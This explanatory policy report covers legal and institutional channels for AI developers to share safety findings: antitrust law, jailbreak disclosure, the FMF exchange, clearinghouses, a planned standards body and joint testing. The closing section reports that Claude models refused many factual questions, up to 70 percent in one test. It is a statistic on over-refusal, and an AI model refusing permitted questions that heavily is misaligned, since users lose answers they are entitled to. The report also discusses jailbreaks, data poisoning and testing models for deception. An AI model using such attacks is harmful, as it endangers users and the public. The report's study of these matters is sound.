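Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a poor defence. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points to a Supreme Court case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding among themselves by arguing that price competition would produce dangerous engineering. The court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for the public. Judges might be more receptive to a monitored AI pause, because the dangers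 are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't the companies' customers. But a developer would have to risk years of litigation to learn whether a court would accept the defence.

Developers will trust one another to pause only if they write down what triggers the pause, how they will verify it and what happens to any developer that cheats. Each of those documents also makes the pause easier to attack in court, because it helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

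The same difficulty could obstruct government testing. If several developers thought a review longer than the June order's 30 days would be safer, but each feared falling behind if it alone accepted one, they would want to agree on a longer review. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that fear of antitrust law would probably stop them.

### Laws and guidance that could protect cooperation

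The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already provides some protection by guaranteeing rule-of-reason treatment for joint research and for organisations that write technical standards. This could help the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. Participants can also limit their liability to actual damages, rather than triple damages, by notifying the Justice Department and the FTC. In the example above, this would reduce the expected cost of an exchange from $3 million to $1 million.

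Designing safety tests together would probably qualify. But the act's protection for joint research covers only people who make or carry out a contract, and Just Security objects that formal contracts seldom suit fast-moving research. An engineer who discovers a jailbreak can't wait for a contract before reporting it. A standing contract might cover such reports, since the act's definition of joint research includes exchanging research information.

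The act doesn't cover pauses, because it excludes agreements that restrict how participants market or distribute their products. Felstead suggests amending it to cover pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and follow a transparent process that others can review.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further by exempting companies from antitrust law when they exchange signs of a cyberattack, or ways to defend against one, for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption would often cover sharing a software flaw that Mythos finds, but not a jailbreak that yields help with a biological virus.

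That law was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress has extended it only to December 11, 2026. The House passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, but by early November the Senate had not begun debating its own version, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Anyone who relies on the exemption should check whether Congress has renewed the law.

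In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed a similar exemption for AI, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It covers risks such as help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control over a model, and theft of models by China and three other countries. Its main rules are these:

- Companies may exchange information and help in good faith, as long as no more than an insubstantial part of the exchange serves another purpose.
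- They may agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first send the Justice Department a written notice describing the danger and the restriction.
- A company that receives information must have internal controls that limit its use for anything else.
- In court, the companies have to prove that they qualify. Even if they do, the Attorney General can get an injunction by showing that their cooperation would probably increase the overall risk.

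The rules for exchanging information look sound, but the rules for delays are looser. Companies have to notify the Justice Department but don't need its approval, the bill sets no time limit, and the notice is exempt from public-records requests. The clause that rules out price fixing, market division and boycotts covers only exchanges of information, so for delays the main safeguard is the companies' purpose. An expiry date and a public summary of each notice would make abuse harder without exposing dangerous details.

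Google and several AI safety groups endorsed the bill, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office. Its list of endorsers does not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

Another route, section 708 of the Defense Production Act, needs no new law. The president can invite competitors to make voluntary agreements that serve national defence. The Attorney General must first find that the agreement is necessary and that a less restrictive one could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. The government ordinarily publishes the agreement, and the companies usually meet in public. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* reports that the Trump administration has used the section twice, for munitions and nuclear energy. Section 708 gives more protection than the 1993 act, but no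 published court decision has tested its limits. It would suit a planned programme of joint testing, or even a pause, better than an urgent warning between engineers.

The quickest remedy is for the Justice Department and the FTC to explain how they would treat safety cooperation. They did this for cybersecurity in April 2014, when they said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing. Enough doubt remained that Congress passed the 2015 law 20 months later.

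The two agencies published guidelines for competitors in general in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. They have since asked the public for comments on a replacement. According to Just Security, this process had produced nothing specific to AI security by August 2026.

The old guidelines would not have reassured the leading developers much anyway, because the "safety zones" in them covered only groups with at most 20 percent of a market, or research projects that faced at least three independent rivals. New guidelines could instead list the kinds of safety findings developers may exchange and the details they must leave out.

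A developer can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about a particular plan, though a reply often takes months. The department may answer that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't state its intentions. The last answer leaves the developer more worried than before. Neither guidelines nor letters can stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing.

Guidance would probably be enough for most jailbreak reports and joint tests, since they carry little legal risk. A joint pause needs stronger protection, from a statute or an agreement that the government oversees.

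### Amodei's request and the dispute of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reported that he asked for continuous access for outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on their pace. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of his plan within hours.

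Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told reporters that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. He compared this work to airlines helping one another on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

Both men can be right, because Lehane was talking about coordination on safety in general and Amodei wanted to discuss limits on pace. Airlines don't need an antitrust exemption to exchange reports of faulty engines, but they might need one to agree to fly fewer planes.

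Still, there is evidence that lawyers also hold back the less risky kinds of cooperation. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify Chinese companies that copy their models. Antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to stop the copying, even though they had a commercial reason to work together. Meserole's members would benefit from an exemption, though, and so might any company that wants an excuse for keeping quiet. The Just Security article also comes from supporters of the Schiff–Banks bill, who advised its sponsors. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 without an exemption.

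Critics suspected that the leaders wanted to protect their position. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepted that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* warned that new rules would burden small companies most.

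A joint slowdown could preserve the leaders' ranking and leave their customers with older products. It could also help challengers, since a company outside the agreement would be free to catch up. The leaders would then have a motive to press for rules that bind everyone, and the critics' worry about small companies is strongest there. Amodei's critics have a good case against letting a few companies set the pace in private, but a much weaker one against an exemption for jailbreak reports, which small developers could also use. Even Felstead, who favours protection for safety cooperation, opposes a general exemption for AI companies.

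President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" on September 14. His accord with six AI companies two weeks later set no limit on speed.

Claims Journal reported in mid-September that congressional negotiators had added the Schiff–Banks proposal for an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) described a narrow exemption that senators had secured earlier in the year. Neither report shows that the exemption has become law, so a developer shouldn't act as if it had.

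Congress could also impose duties directly. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, pass outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Companies wouldn't need an antitrust exemption to meet those duties, but the draft would not by itself authorise them to agree on a common pace.

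### Obstacles outside antitrust law

A trade secret keeps its legal protection only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that describes its safeguards to rivals without a confidentiality agreement may lose the right to sue a rival that copies them. The recipient also takes a risk, because if one of its engineers reads a rival's method and later builds something similar, the rival may accuse it of theft. A recipient can reduce that risk by giving the reports only to people who don't design products.

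Reports to the government may become public, because anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, but the agency has to apply the exemption, and a requester can challenge its decision in court. The Schiff–Banks bill would protect notices of a joint delay but not a jailbreak report that a developer sends to CAISI. The 2015 cyber law does prevent public release of the threat information that companies share under it.

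Classification can stop a finding from reaching the people who need it. The government generally can't classify a company's own finding unless the government controls the information, though it treats nuclear-weapon designs as secret no matter who produces them. But the June order's hacking tests are secret, so a developer's engineers may need security clearances to learn how their own model did. The agency that runs a secret test should therefore write an unclassified version that tells the developer what to fix. Each developer also needs at least two people with clearances, so that a warning isn't delayed when one of them is away.

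Export controls can apply when an American company gives technical data to a foreigner, even one who works in California. Sharing a jailbreak of a few sentences is unlikely to need a licence, but sharing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a detailed training method might. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models within weeks, but Lau and colleagues note that it reserved the right to reconsider. A developer that wants to send findings to Britain's AI Security Institute should find out from the department beforehand whether it needs a licence. It should also ask European lawyers about competition law, because an American exemption doesn't bind the European Commission.

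Developers also fear that safety reports will be used against them in court. A victim's lawyer could use a near-miss report to show that the developer knew of a danger and did too little. The recipient takes on a similar risk, because it can't claim ignorance after reading the warning. American evidence rules generally keep plaintiffs from using a later repair as proof of negligence, but they don't shield the original report. A contract between developers can't solve this problem, because it doesn't bind a victim who never signed it.

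Legislation could protect AI developers from some lawsuits over sharing safety information, as the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does for companies that share information about cyber threats. This would encourage developers to report dangers, but complete secrecy would deprive victims of evidence that a company had ignored a known danger. A fair compromise is to keep the shared report out of court while leaving the underlying test results and internal records available as evidence. A developer could then warn others without adding to its legal risk, and could still be held liable if it had ignored the problem.

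### A checklist for a sharing agreement

Before the first exchange, the parties should settle the following in writing:

- Which findings the agreement covers, such as jailbreaks, near misses and failed safeguards, and what safety purpose the exchange serves.
- Which subjects are off limits, including prices, costs, customers, launch dates and business plans.
- Which findings a named researcher may send at once, and which need a lawyer's approval first.
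- That each developer decides alone what to do about a finding. Any joint delay needs a separate agreement and separate legal advice.
- Who may read a report at the receiving company, what they may use it for, and when they must delete it.
- That the sender keeps its trade secrets and gives no licence to use them.
- Which agencies may receive copies, whether they may pass them to regulators or foreign governments, and whether they will warn the sender before releasing anything.
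- Who holds the necessary clearances, and who checks for export restrictions.
- That sending a report is not an admission of fault, and that nothing in the agreement stops a company or an employee from warning the authorities.
- How other developers can join. Open, published criteria make it harder for an outsider to argue that the group is a closed club.
- Which laws the agreement relies on, when they expire, and who stops or changes the exchange if Congress lets one lapse.

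## Choosing a channel for routine sharing

Once the parties know which findings they may lawfully exchange, they need a regular way to deliver them. There are five common designs:

| Design | Who runs it | Who may join | What flows | What recipients may do with it | Who must act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct exchange | Two developers | Those two | Anything they agree on, such as a jailbreak that works on both their models | Whatever their contract permits | Nobody, unless the contract requires it |
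| Industry forum | A non-profit that its members support | Companies the forum admits | Findings in agreed categories | Safety and security work | Nobody |
| Government clearinghouse | A public agency | Anyone may report, and the agency picks the recipients | Reports of flaws or dangerous capabilities | Whatever law and secrecy rules allow | Agencies with a mandate, and companies if a law obliges them |
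| Sector analysis centre | A non-profit for one industry | Companies in that industry, often for a fee | Signs of attacks, software flaws and defences | Depends on a label the sender attaches | Each member, for its own systems |
| Self-regulatory body | The industry, usually under a public regulator | Every company the rules cover | Test results, audits and incident reports | Judge whether members follow the rules | Members, if the body can punish them |

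Two developers can start sharing as soon as their lawyers agree on a contract, and each knows who will read what it sends. But six developers would need 15 contracts to connect every pair, and twelve would need 66. A forum replaces these contracts with one agreement, although each member then has to trust all the others, including the least careful.

The best way to choose a channel is to identify who must act on the information. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, a forum of AI developers can reach all those companies at once. If the danger is an attack on water plants, the plants' managers need the warning, and no such forum reaches them. Most developers will therefore need more than one channel.

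### Sector analysis centres

American industries began running information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) in the late 1990s, after a presidential directive encouraged them to pool warnings about attacks on critical infrastructure. Banks, electricity companies and water utilities each have one. A bank that notices a new kind of break-in sends the details to its centre, where analysts check the report, remove the bank's name if asked, and alert the other members.

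Senders usually mark a report with a colour to show who may read it. Recipients may not share a report marked red. They may share one marked amber with colleagues and clients who need it, and one marked green with others in their field. Anyone may read a report marked clear. The colours serve roughly the same purpose as the tiers of recipients described earlier, and an engineer can apply them in seconds.

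Banks have good reason to share reports through ISACs because the same criminals attack all of them, and a report mostly exposes the criminals. An AI developer that reports a jailbreak, however, exposes a weakness in its own product. ISACs are therefore a better model for sharing news of attackers than for sharing test results. Similarly, in their plan for an early-warning office, Kraprayoon and colleagues thought ISACs could be a basis for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities, but wanted a separate process for new AI capabilities.

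The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. When Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum told Congress in June 2026 which channels were working, he did not mention one. He advised policymakers to feed information about frontier models into existing channels because trusted relationships take time to build (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Although his organisation runs one of those channels, the advice makes sense for operators such as small water utilities, which already get warnings from their own sector's centre and have no staff to spare for another.

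### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main exchange between AI developers began in March 2025, when every member of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement. The forum had been working towards one since its launch in July 2023. Members' technical experts and lawyers spent about a year settling its scope and legal protections, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In the meantime, the forum tested information sharing with material that members were publishing anyway. It notified researchers at the other companies about several jailbreaks from Anthropic and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users.

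The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model's safety or security. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. Members can share who is behind an attempt and how the attackers work.
- Capabilities of concern are skills that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, hacking, and acting without human control.

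The Frontier Model Forum allows recipients to use a finding for nine purposes, each limited to safety and security: detecting threats, training models to be safer, preparing for incidents, designing tests, strengthening safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal policies, monitoring their systems for misuse, and looking for weaknesses in those systems.

If Anthropic tells Google how its testers brought out a model's hacking skill, Google may use the method to build a test but not to improve Gemini's hacking. This limit protects Anthropic and avoids adding to a race between labs. It is hard to enforce because engineers can't forget what they have read, which is another reason to keep incoming reports away from people who design products.

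After nearly a year, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The forum had also used the exchange to write guidance on how models should answer dual-use questions about biology and hacking, and to build datasets for testing models. It planned to invite other frontier developers, set up channels with governments where needed, and share tools too sensitive to publish.

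The forum has posted three updates on the programme. None gives the number of findings, how they split between the three categories, how many members contributed, or how long repairs took after a warning. The updates also don't identify who checks that recipients keep to the nine purposes, or describe any case in which a warning led to a particular fix. An outsider therefore can't tell whether many members contribute or two companies send nearly everything.

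Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager, and Adam Gleave, who heads the safety non-profit FAR.AI, have asked the developers to publish how much they use the channel. Yearly totals for each category would carry little risk. Publishing the jailbreaks would be reckless, and naming the company behind each finding might discourage further reports.

As of May 2026, only the forum's six members could take part. xAI, for example, was not a member, so it might never learn through the forum of a jailbreak that worked on both its model and OpenAI's. Government agencies were not members either, and learned of a finding only if a developer told them separately.

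### What the exchange on model copying shows

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to share information about Chinese companies that copied their models. Training one model on another's answers, called *distillation*, is common and often legitimate, but the Chinese companies were doing it on a large scale and in violation of the developers' terms of service.

There is a safety case for sharing this information because, as Meserole told Congress, a copy picks up the original's abilities without its safeguards. Warning others about copying also helps protect the sender's revenue, and it causes little embarrassment because the sender is blaming an outsider. All three companies had already complained publicly about distillation in February. A warning that the sender's own model gives dangerous help with a virus has neither advantage.

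Members therefore seem to share information most readily when they profit from doing so and somebody else is at fault. However, the evidence is thin. The exchange on copying became known through the press, and members may have shared just as much about pathogens without any reporter hearing of it. The commercial motive also did not remove the antitrust worries about sharing information on copying that Meserole described to Congress.

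If a finding has no commercial value, a channel could reward the sender with public credit or free testing of a fix, as well as access to other members' findings.

### How one finding would pass through a clearinghouse

A clearinghouse receives findings, sorts them and passes them to those who can act. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues designed one for the US government in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), based on the private disclosure of software flaws. It is meant to give defenders as much time as possible before the public, and therefore attackers, learn that a capability exists. The office that Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed would run the clearinghouse.

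Staff at Alder, the invented developer from the water-plant example, are testing an unreleased model and discover that it can break into a common type of pump controller without human help.

1. Alder is the *finder*. Its staff write a report on what the model did, how they tested it and how sure they are. A law would oblige large developers to report. Government testers, contractors and independent researchers could be finders too.
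2. The *coordinator*, a government office, receives the report over a secure channel and asks for anything that is missing.
3. The coordinator's staff carry out *triage*, which means deciding how serious the report is and who needs it. O'Brien and colleagues want a common scale for this, like the one CISA uses for software flaws, which runs from "track" to "act". Alder's report would rank high because the controllers are in use and the attack needs no expert.
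4. The report goes to an *agency working group* made up of officials, companies and outside experts, with one agency in the lead. For water plants that could be the Environmental Protection Agency. The group checks Alder's result and agrees on a plan.
5. The *defenders* carry it out. Alder delays the release, and its cloud provider tightens security around the model. The controller's maker uses the same model to search for flaws and writes a fix, which the plants install.
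6. Alder releases the model and publishes a summary.

O'Brien and colleagues also discuss a biological case, in which an open-source design tool becomes noticeably better at designing pathogens. Nobody can withdraw a tool that people have already downloaded, so the reports would mainly help the government follow the tool's progress and develop countermeasures over time.

Some of this system exists in December 2026. There are more finders than in 2024, including CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute and outside groups such as METR. Project Glasswing already lets some defenders use a dangerous model to repair their own software. The steps between finders and defenders are much weaker. Developers no longer have the federal reporting duty that President Biden's order gave them. The Treasury's clearinghouse collects software flaws, so it could take a report of a flaw in Larch's controller, but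 it is not set up to take a report that a model can find such flaws unaided. The NSA does a kind of triage when it classifies models, but only for hacking.

Choosing a host has also become harder. Kraprayoon and colleagues preferred the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, because it was already receiving developers' reports under Biden's order. They also saw an advantage in CAISI's predecessor, since companies might worry less about reporting to a non-regulator. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that an alleged jailbreak for hacking prompted the Commerce Department to block Anthropic's Fable model in June.

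After that, a developer has reason to fear that reporting a jailbreak to the Commerce Department could get one of its products banned. A coordinator that cannot ban products would probably receive more reports. Kraprayoon and colleagues named two possible hosts outside government, the non-profit MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, in case a government office proved impossible. The coordinator would still have to tell an agency about the most serious dangers, and developers should know in advance which reports it will pass on.

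Vague reporting rules could also overwhelm the office with reports. O'Brien and colleagues found wide agreement among the experts they interviewed that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. They cite the American hotline for child-abuse images as a system struggling with its volume of reports.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Unlike the other channels, a self-regulatory body can punish a member that ignores a finding. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed building one for AI in July 2026, when he was DeepMind's chief executive. He stopped running Google's AI work in August and became DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

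*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Hassabis, proposes a testing body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organization that American stockbrokers pay to regulate them. Developers would give the body their most capable models up to 30 days before release. It would test them for dangerous skills in hacking and biology and for signs of deception, and would update its tests perhaps every three months. Eventually it would write its own secret tests, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. Taking part would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown.

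Demis Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board of his proposed AI watchdog, and that he hoped it would be operating before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called the proposal thoughtful. David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation (Kahn, *A FINRA for AI?*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency that could block releases from its first day (Axios, *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, 2026).

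The White House considered a version under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that supervises FINRA. A draft executive order then stalled. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had opposed it, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. The same account says the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. The three companies had been discussing a joint body since before Amodei's September essay on slowing down, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

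By late September they had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to open it by early 2027. 李 lists four functions:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out how developers should keep the voluntary promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

The list doesn't include passing findings from one developer to another, so the authority would not replace the FMF's exchange.

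The companies had also discussed candidates to lead it, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, but had not yet approached everyone on their list.

### A FINRA without the SEC

The AI authority would be organized like FINRA but would lack its legal backing. American law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so an expelled broker loses its business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. The AI authority would have no government supervisor, and nobody has yet explained what it could do to a developer that ignored it, as Stan noted.

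FINRA has critics even though the SEC oversees it. A former head of enforcement at FINRA said that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules. SLCG, a consulting firm, found that FINRA didn't label any broker as high-risk in the first year it could, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises firms that handle investment lawsuits, so it may be inclined to find fault, but it worked from public records that others can check. The AI authority would also depend on its members' money, and no outside agency would correct it if it became lenient.

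In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose letting AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for the work of defining what counts as safe. They compare the conflict of interest to that of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated. AI companies would commit both money and access to their models, including those used only internally, for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. The authority's founders could adopt all of this without waiting for Congress.

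The planning group has not decided how the authority should divide work with CAISI, or whether it should test models itself. Some members think CAISI has too few resources and want to add tests to those it already runs. Two testers can catch each other's mistakes, but unless both publish their findings, a developer can advertise whichever result is more favorable. Secrecy makes cooperation harder. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's top targets for spies. They recommend deciding before the first test which results will be public, which will go only to the developer and which will be classified.

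A similar effort has started under the White House accord of September 29. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, according to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, but no federal agency supervises them. On December 3, officials and six companies agreed that each company would hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies may therefore choose their auditors before any authority exists to certify auditors. Meta has signed the accord, but the planners do not expect the authority's first round of assessments to include it.

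### Objections from Meta, Cohere and open-model developers

Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). In public, he argued that competition and the fear of lawsuits already give each developer enough reason to be careful. Meta had delayed an AI agent to improve its security without asking its rivals to do the same. It also already used outside evaluators, which he said "other labs can just do" (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*).

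His example is fair for harm to a company's own customers, who may leave or sue. It has little bearing on findings that would mostly help other companies' customers, because a developer can withhold those without losing sales or being sued. Liability also works slowly. Weeks before Zuckerberg spoke, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle states' claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. A payment that large will get any company's attention, but it comes long after the product is released.

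Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to large companies writing them for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis's July proposal partly answers this objection by exempting models below the frontier, which would spare most start-ups and universities, and by giving independent experts and open-source developers seats on the board. But the proposal was for a body under federal oversight. The authority lacks that oversight and its membership is still undecided, so Gomez's objection applies more strongly to it than to the proposal.

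Developers of open models fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry. A company can repair a fault after release if it keeps the model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. A strict test before release therefore puts more pressure on open developers, who have only one chance to pass. Being unable to recall copies is also the best argument for testing open models, since nobody can add a safeguard to those copies later.

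Amodei replied to a related complaint that summer, when Anthropic declined to sign an industry letter against early restrictions on open models. He wrote that the company did not want to ban open models and that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo safety testing (Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg slams OpenAI- Anthropic over 'centralisation' of AI power*). OpenAI and Google signed the letter (BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*), so the authority's founders don't share one position on the subject.

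According to 李, the planners expect to leave Meta and many open-model developers out of the first round. This spares those companies the burden of testing, but means that the authority would at first test only companies that volunteered. To win over its critics, the authority could publish the threshold at which a model counts as frontier, test small developers' models for free, and let an outside panel hear appeals.

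### What outsiders meet when they report a flaw

All of these channels work best for insiders. A university researcher or hobbyist who finds a jailbreak doesn't belong to any forum and often has no good way to tell the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have both reported jailbreaks or tested models for developers, described the options in August 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite reporting route. Both ran programmes that paid for reports of findings about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher had to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a grade based on criteria the company kept private. Under Anthropic's terms, participants needed permission to discuss even a problem the company had already fixed.

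Google, Meta and xAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argued that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. It pointed people to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to explain a jailbreak method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a serious failure of its model's safeguards and got only an automated reply.

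A researcher may also be afraid to report anything, because looking for dangerous answers usually breaks a developer's terms of use, and the safe harbours that protect people who look for software flaws may not cover jailbreaks. Fear of liability may also keep the developer from replying.

An NDA is useful until the company fixes the jailbreak, because a leak before then can help criminals. But the fix removes most of that danger, so an NDA without an end date mainly protects the company's reputation. It can also stop the researcher from warning other developers. If a jailbreak works on four companies' models and the researcher has signed an NDA with one of them, the other three may hear of it only if that company passes it on through the FMF.

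Anthropic opened a better route for reporting jailbreaks that enable hacking after the government blocked Fable. Anyone can report one without an NDA, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for reports, and it doesn't cover biological or chemical findings. Anthropic also published a severity scale for these jailbreaks, which it wrote with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Sharing a scale makes it harder for any one company to play down a report.

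Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to accept reports all year, publish its grading criteria, and limit its NDAs so that researchers can warn governments and other developers. In the longer run, they want an independent clearinghouse that would grade each report, notify all affected developers at once, give them a limited time to fix the problem, and then let the finder publish and collect a reward. The clearinghouse would also publish figures on how often jailbreaks occur and how long each developer takes to fix them.

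The closest existing model is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon, which has handled software flaws in this way since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the centre. Developers don't have to respond, but they could quickly make the tool useful if each named one person to answer the centre's messages within a day and promised not to sue or ban anyone who uses it to report a flaw in good faith.

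## Running safety tests and research together

A single laboratory or agency cannot investigate some dangers on its own. Anthropic's engineers are not allowed to read classified files on bomb design, and the government physicists who are allowed to read them have no frontier model of their own. Even when no secrets are involved, a developer's staff tend to look for the failures they already expect.

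The parties to a joint test should settle six questions in writing before it starts:

| Question | Usual answers | What depends on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose model, and which version? | A public model, or one the developer has not yet released | A test of a public model comes too late to affect its launch, but early access reveals the developer's plans |
| Which safeguards come off? | None, the filters around the model, or also the refusals trained into it | Whether the test measures the product, the model or the underlying skill |
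| Whose test questions? | The developer's, the tester's, or a third party's | A developer that has seen the questions can train its model to pass |
| Who sees the raw outputs? | Both sides, or the tester alone | Automatic scoring makes mistakes that only a reader of the answers will notice |
| Who may publish? | Either side freely, or the tester with the developer's approval | Whether outsiders hear bad news |
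| Who must fix the problems? | The developer, by a set date, or nobody | Whether the test makes anyone safer |

The choice of which safeguards to leave on during a test can change the result completely. In an invented example, a tester asks 100 times for help growing a dangerous virus. The finished product blocks 99 of the requests. With the filters off, the model itself refuses 80. A special version without trained refusals answers all 100, and half of its answers are correct. The first result measures the risk from ordinary customers, the second shows how much the product relies on its filters, and the third indicates what a thief could do with a stolen copy after removing the refusals.

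### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's models. They published the results on August 27, and OpenAI (2025) called the joint testing the first major exercise of this kind between developers.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already public. Each company used the other's developer API, with some external filters relaxed. Each wrote its own questions, read the raw answers and published its own report. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, say the companies exchanged results before publishing to avoid misunderstandings. Neither company announced a commitment to fix what the other found.

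The best-known figure is that the Claude models refused as many as 70 percent of the questions in OpenAI's tests for *hallucination*, in which a model states something false as fact. The models had to answer short factual questions, including some about real people, without looking anything up. Opus and Sonnet each refused about a third of the history questions, but on music Opus refused 62 percent and Sonnet 81 percent. Even so, Sonnet was right on only a quarter of the music questions it attempted.

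On the questions about people, the Claude models had an extremely low hallucination rate because they often refused to answer. They refused almost ten times as often as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also hallucinated more.

On the short questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. They differed mainly in how often they answered. Suppose two models are right half the time when they answer. One answers 30 questions out of 100, getting 15 right and 15 wrong. The other answers 90, getting 45 right and 45 wrong. A hospital would probably prefer the first model and a quiz team the second, so a low hallucination rate is hard to interpret without the refusal rate.

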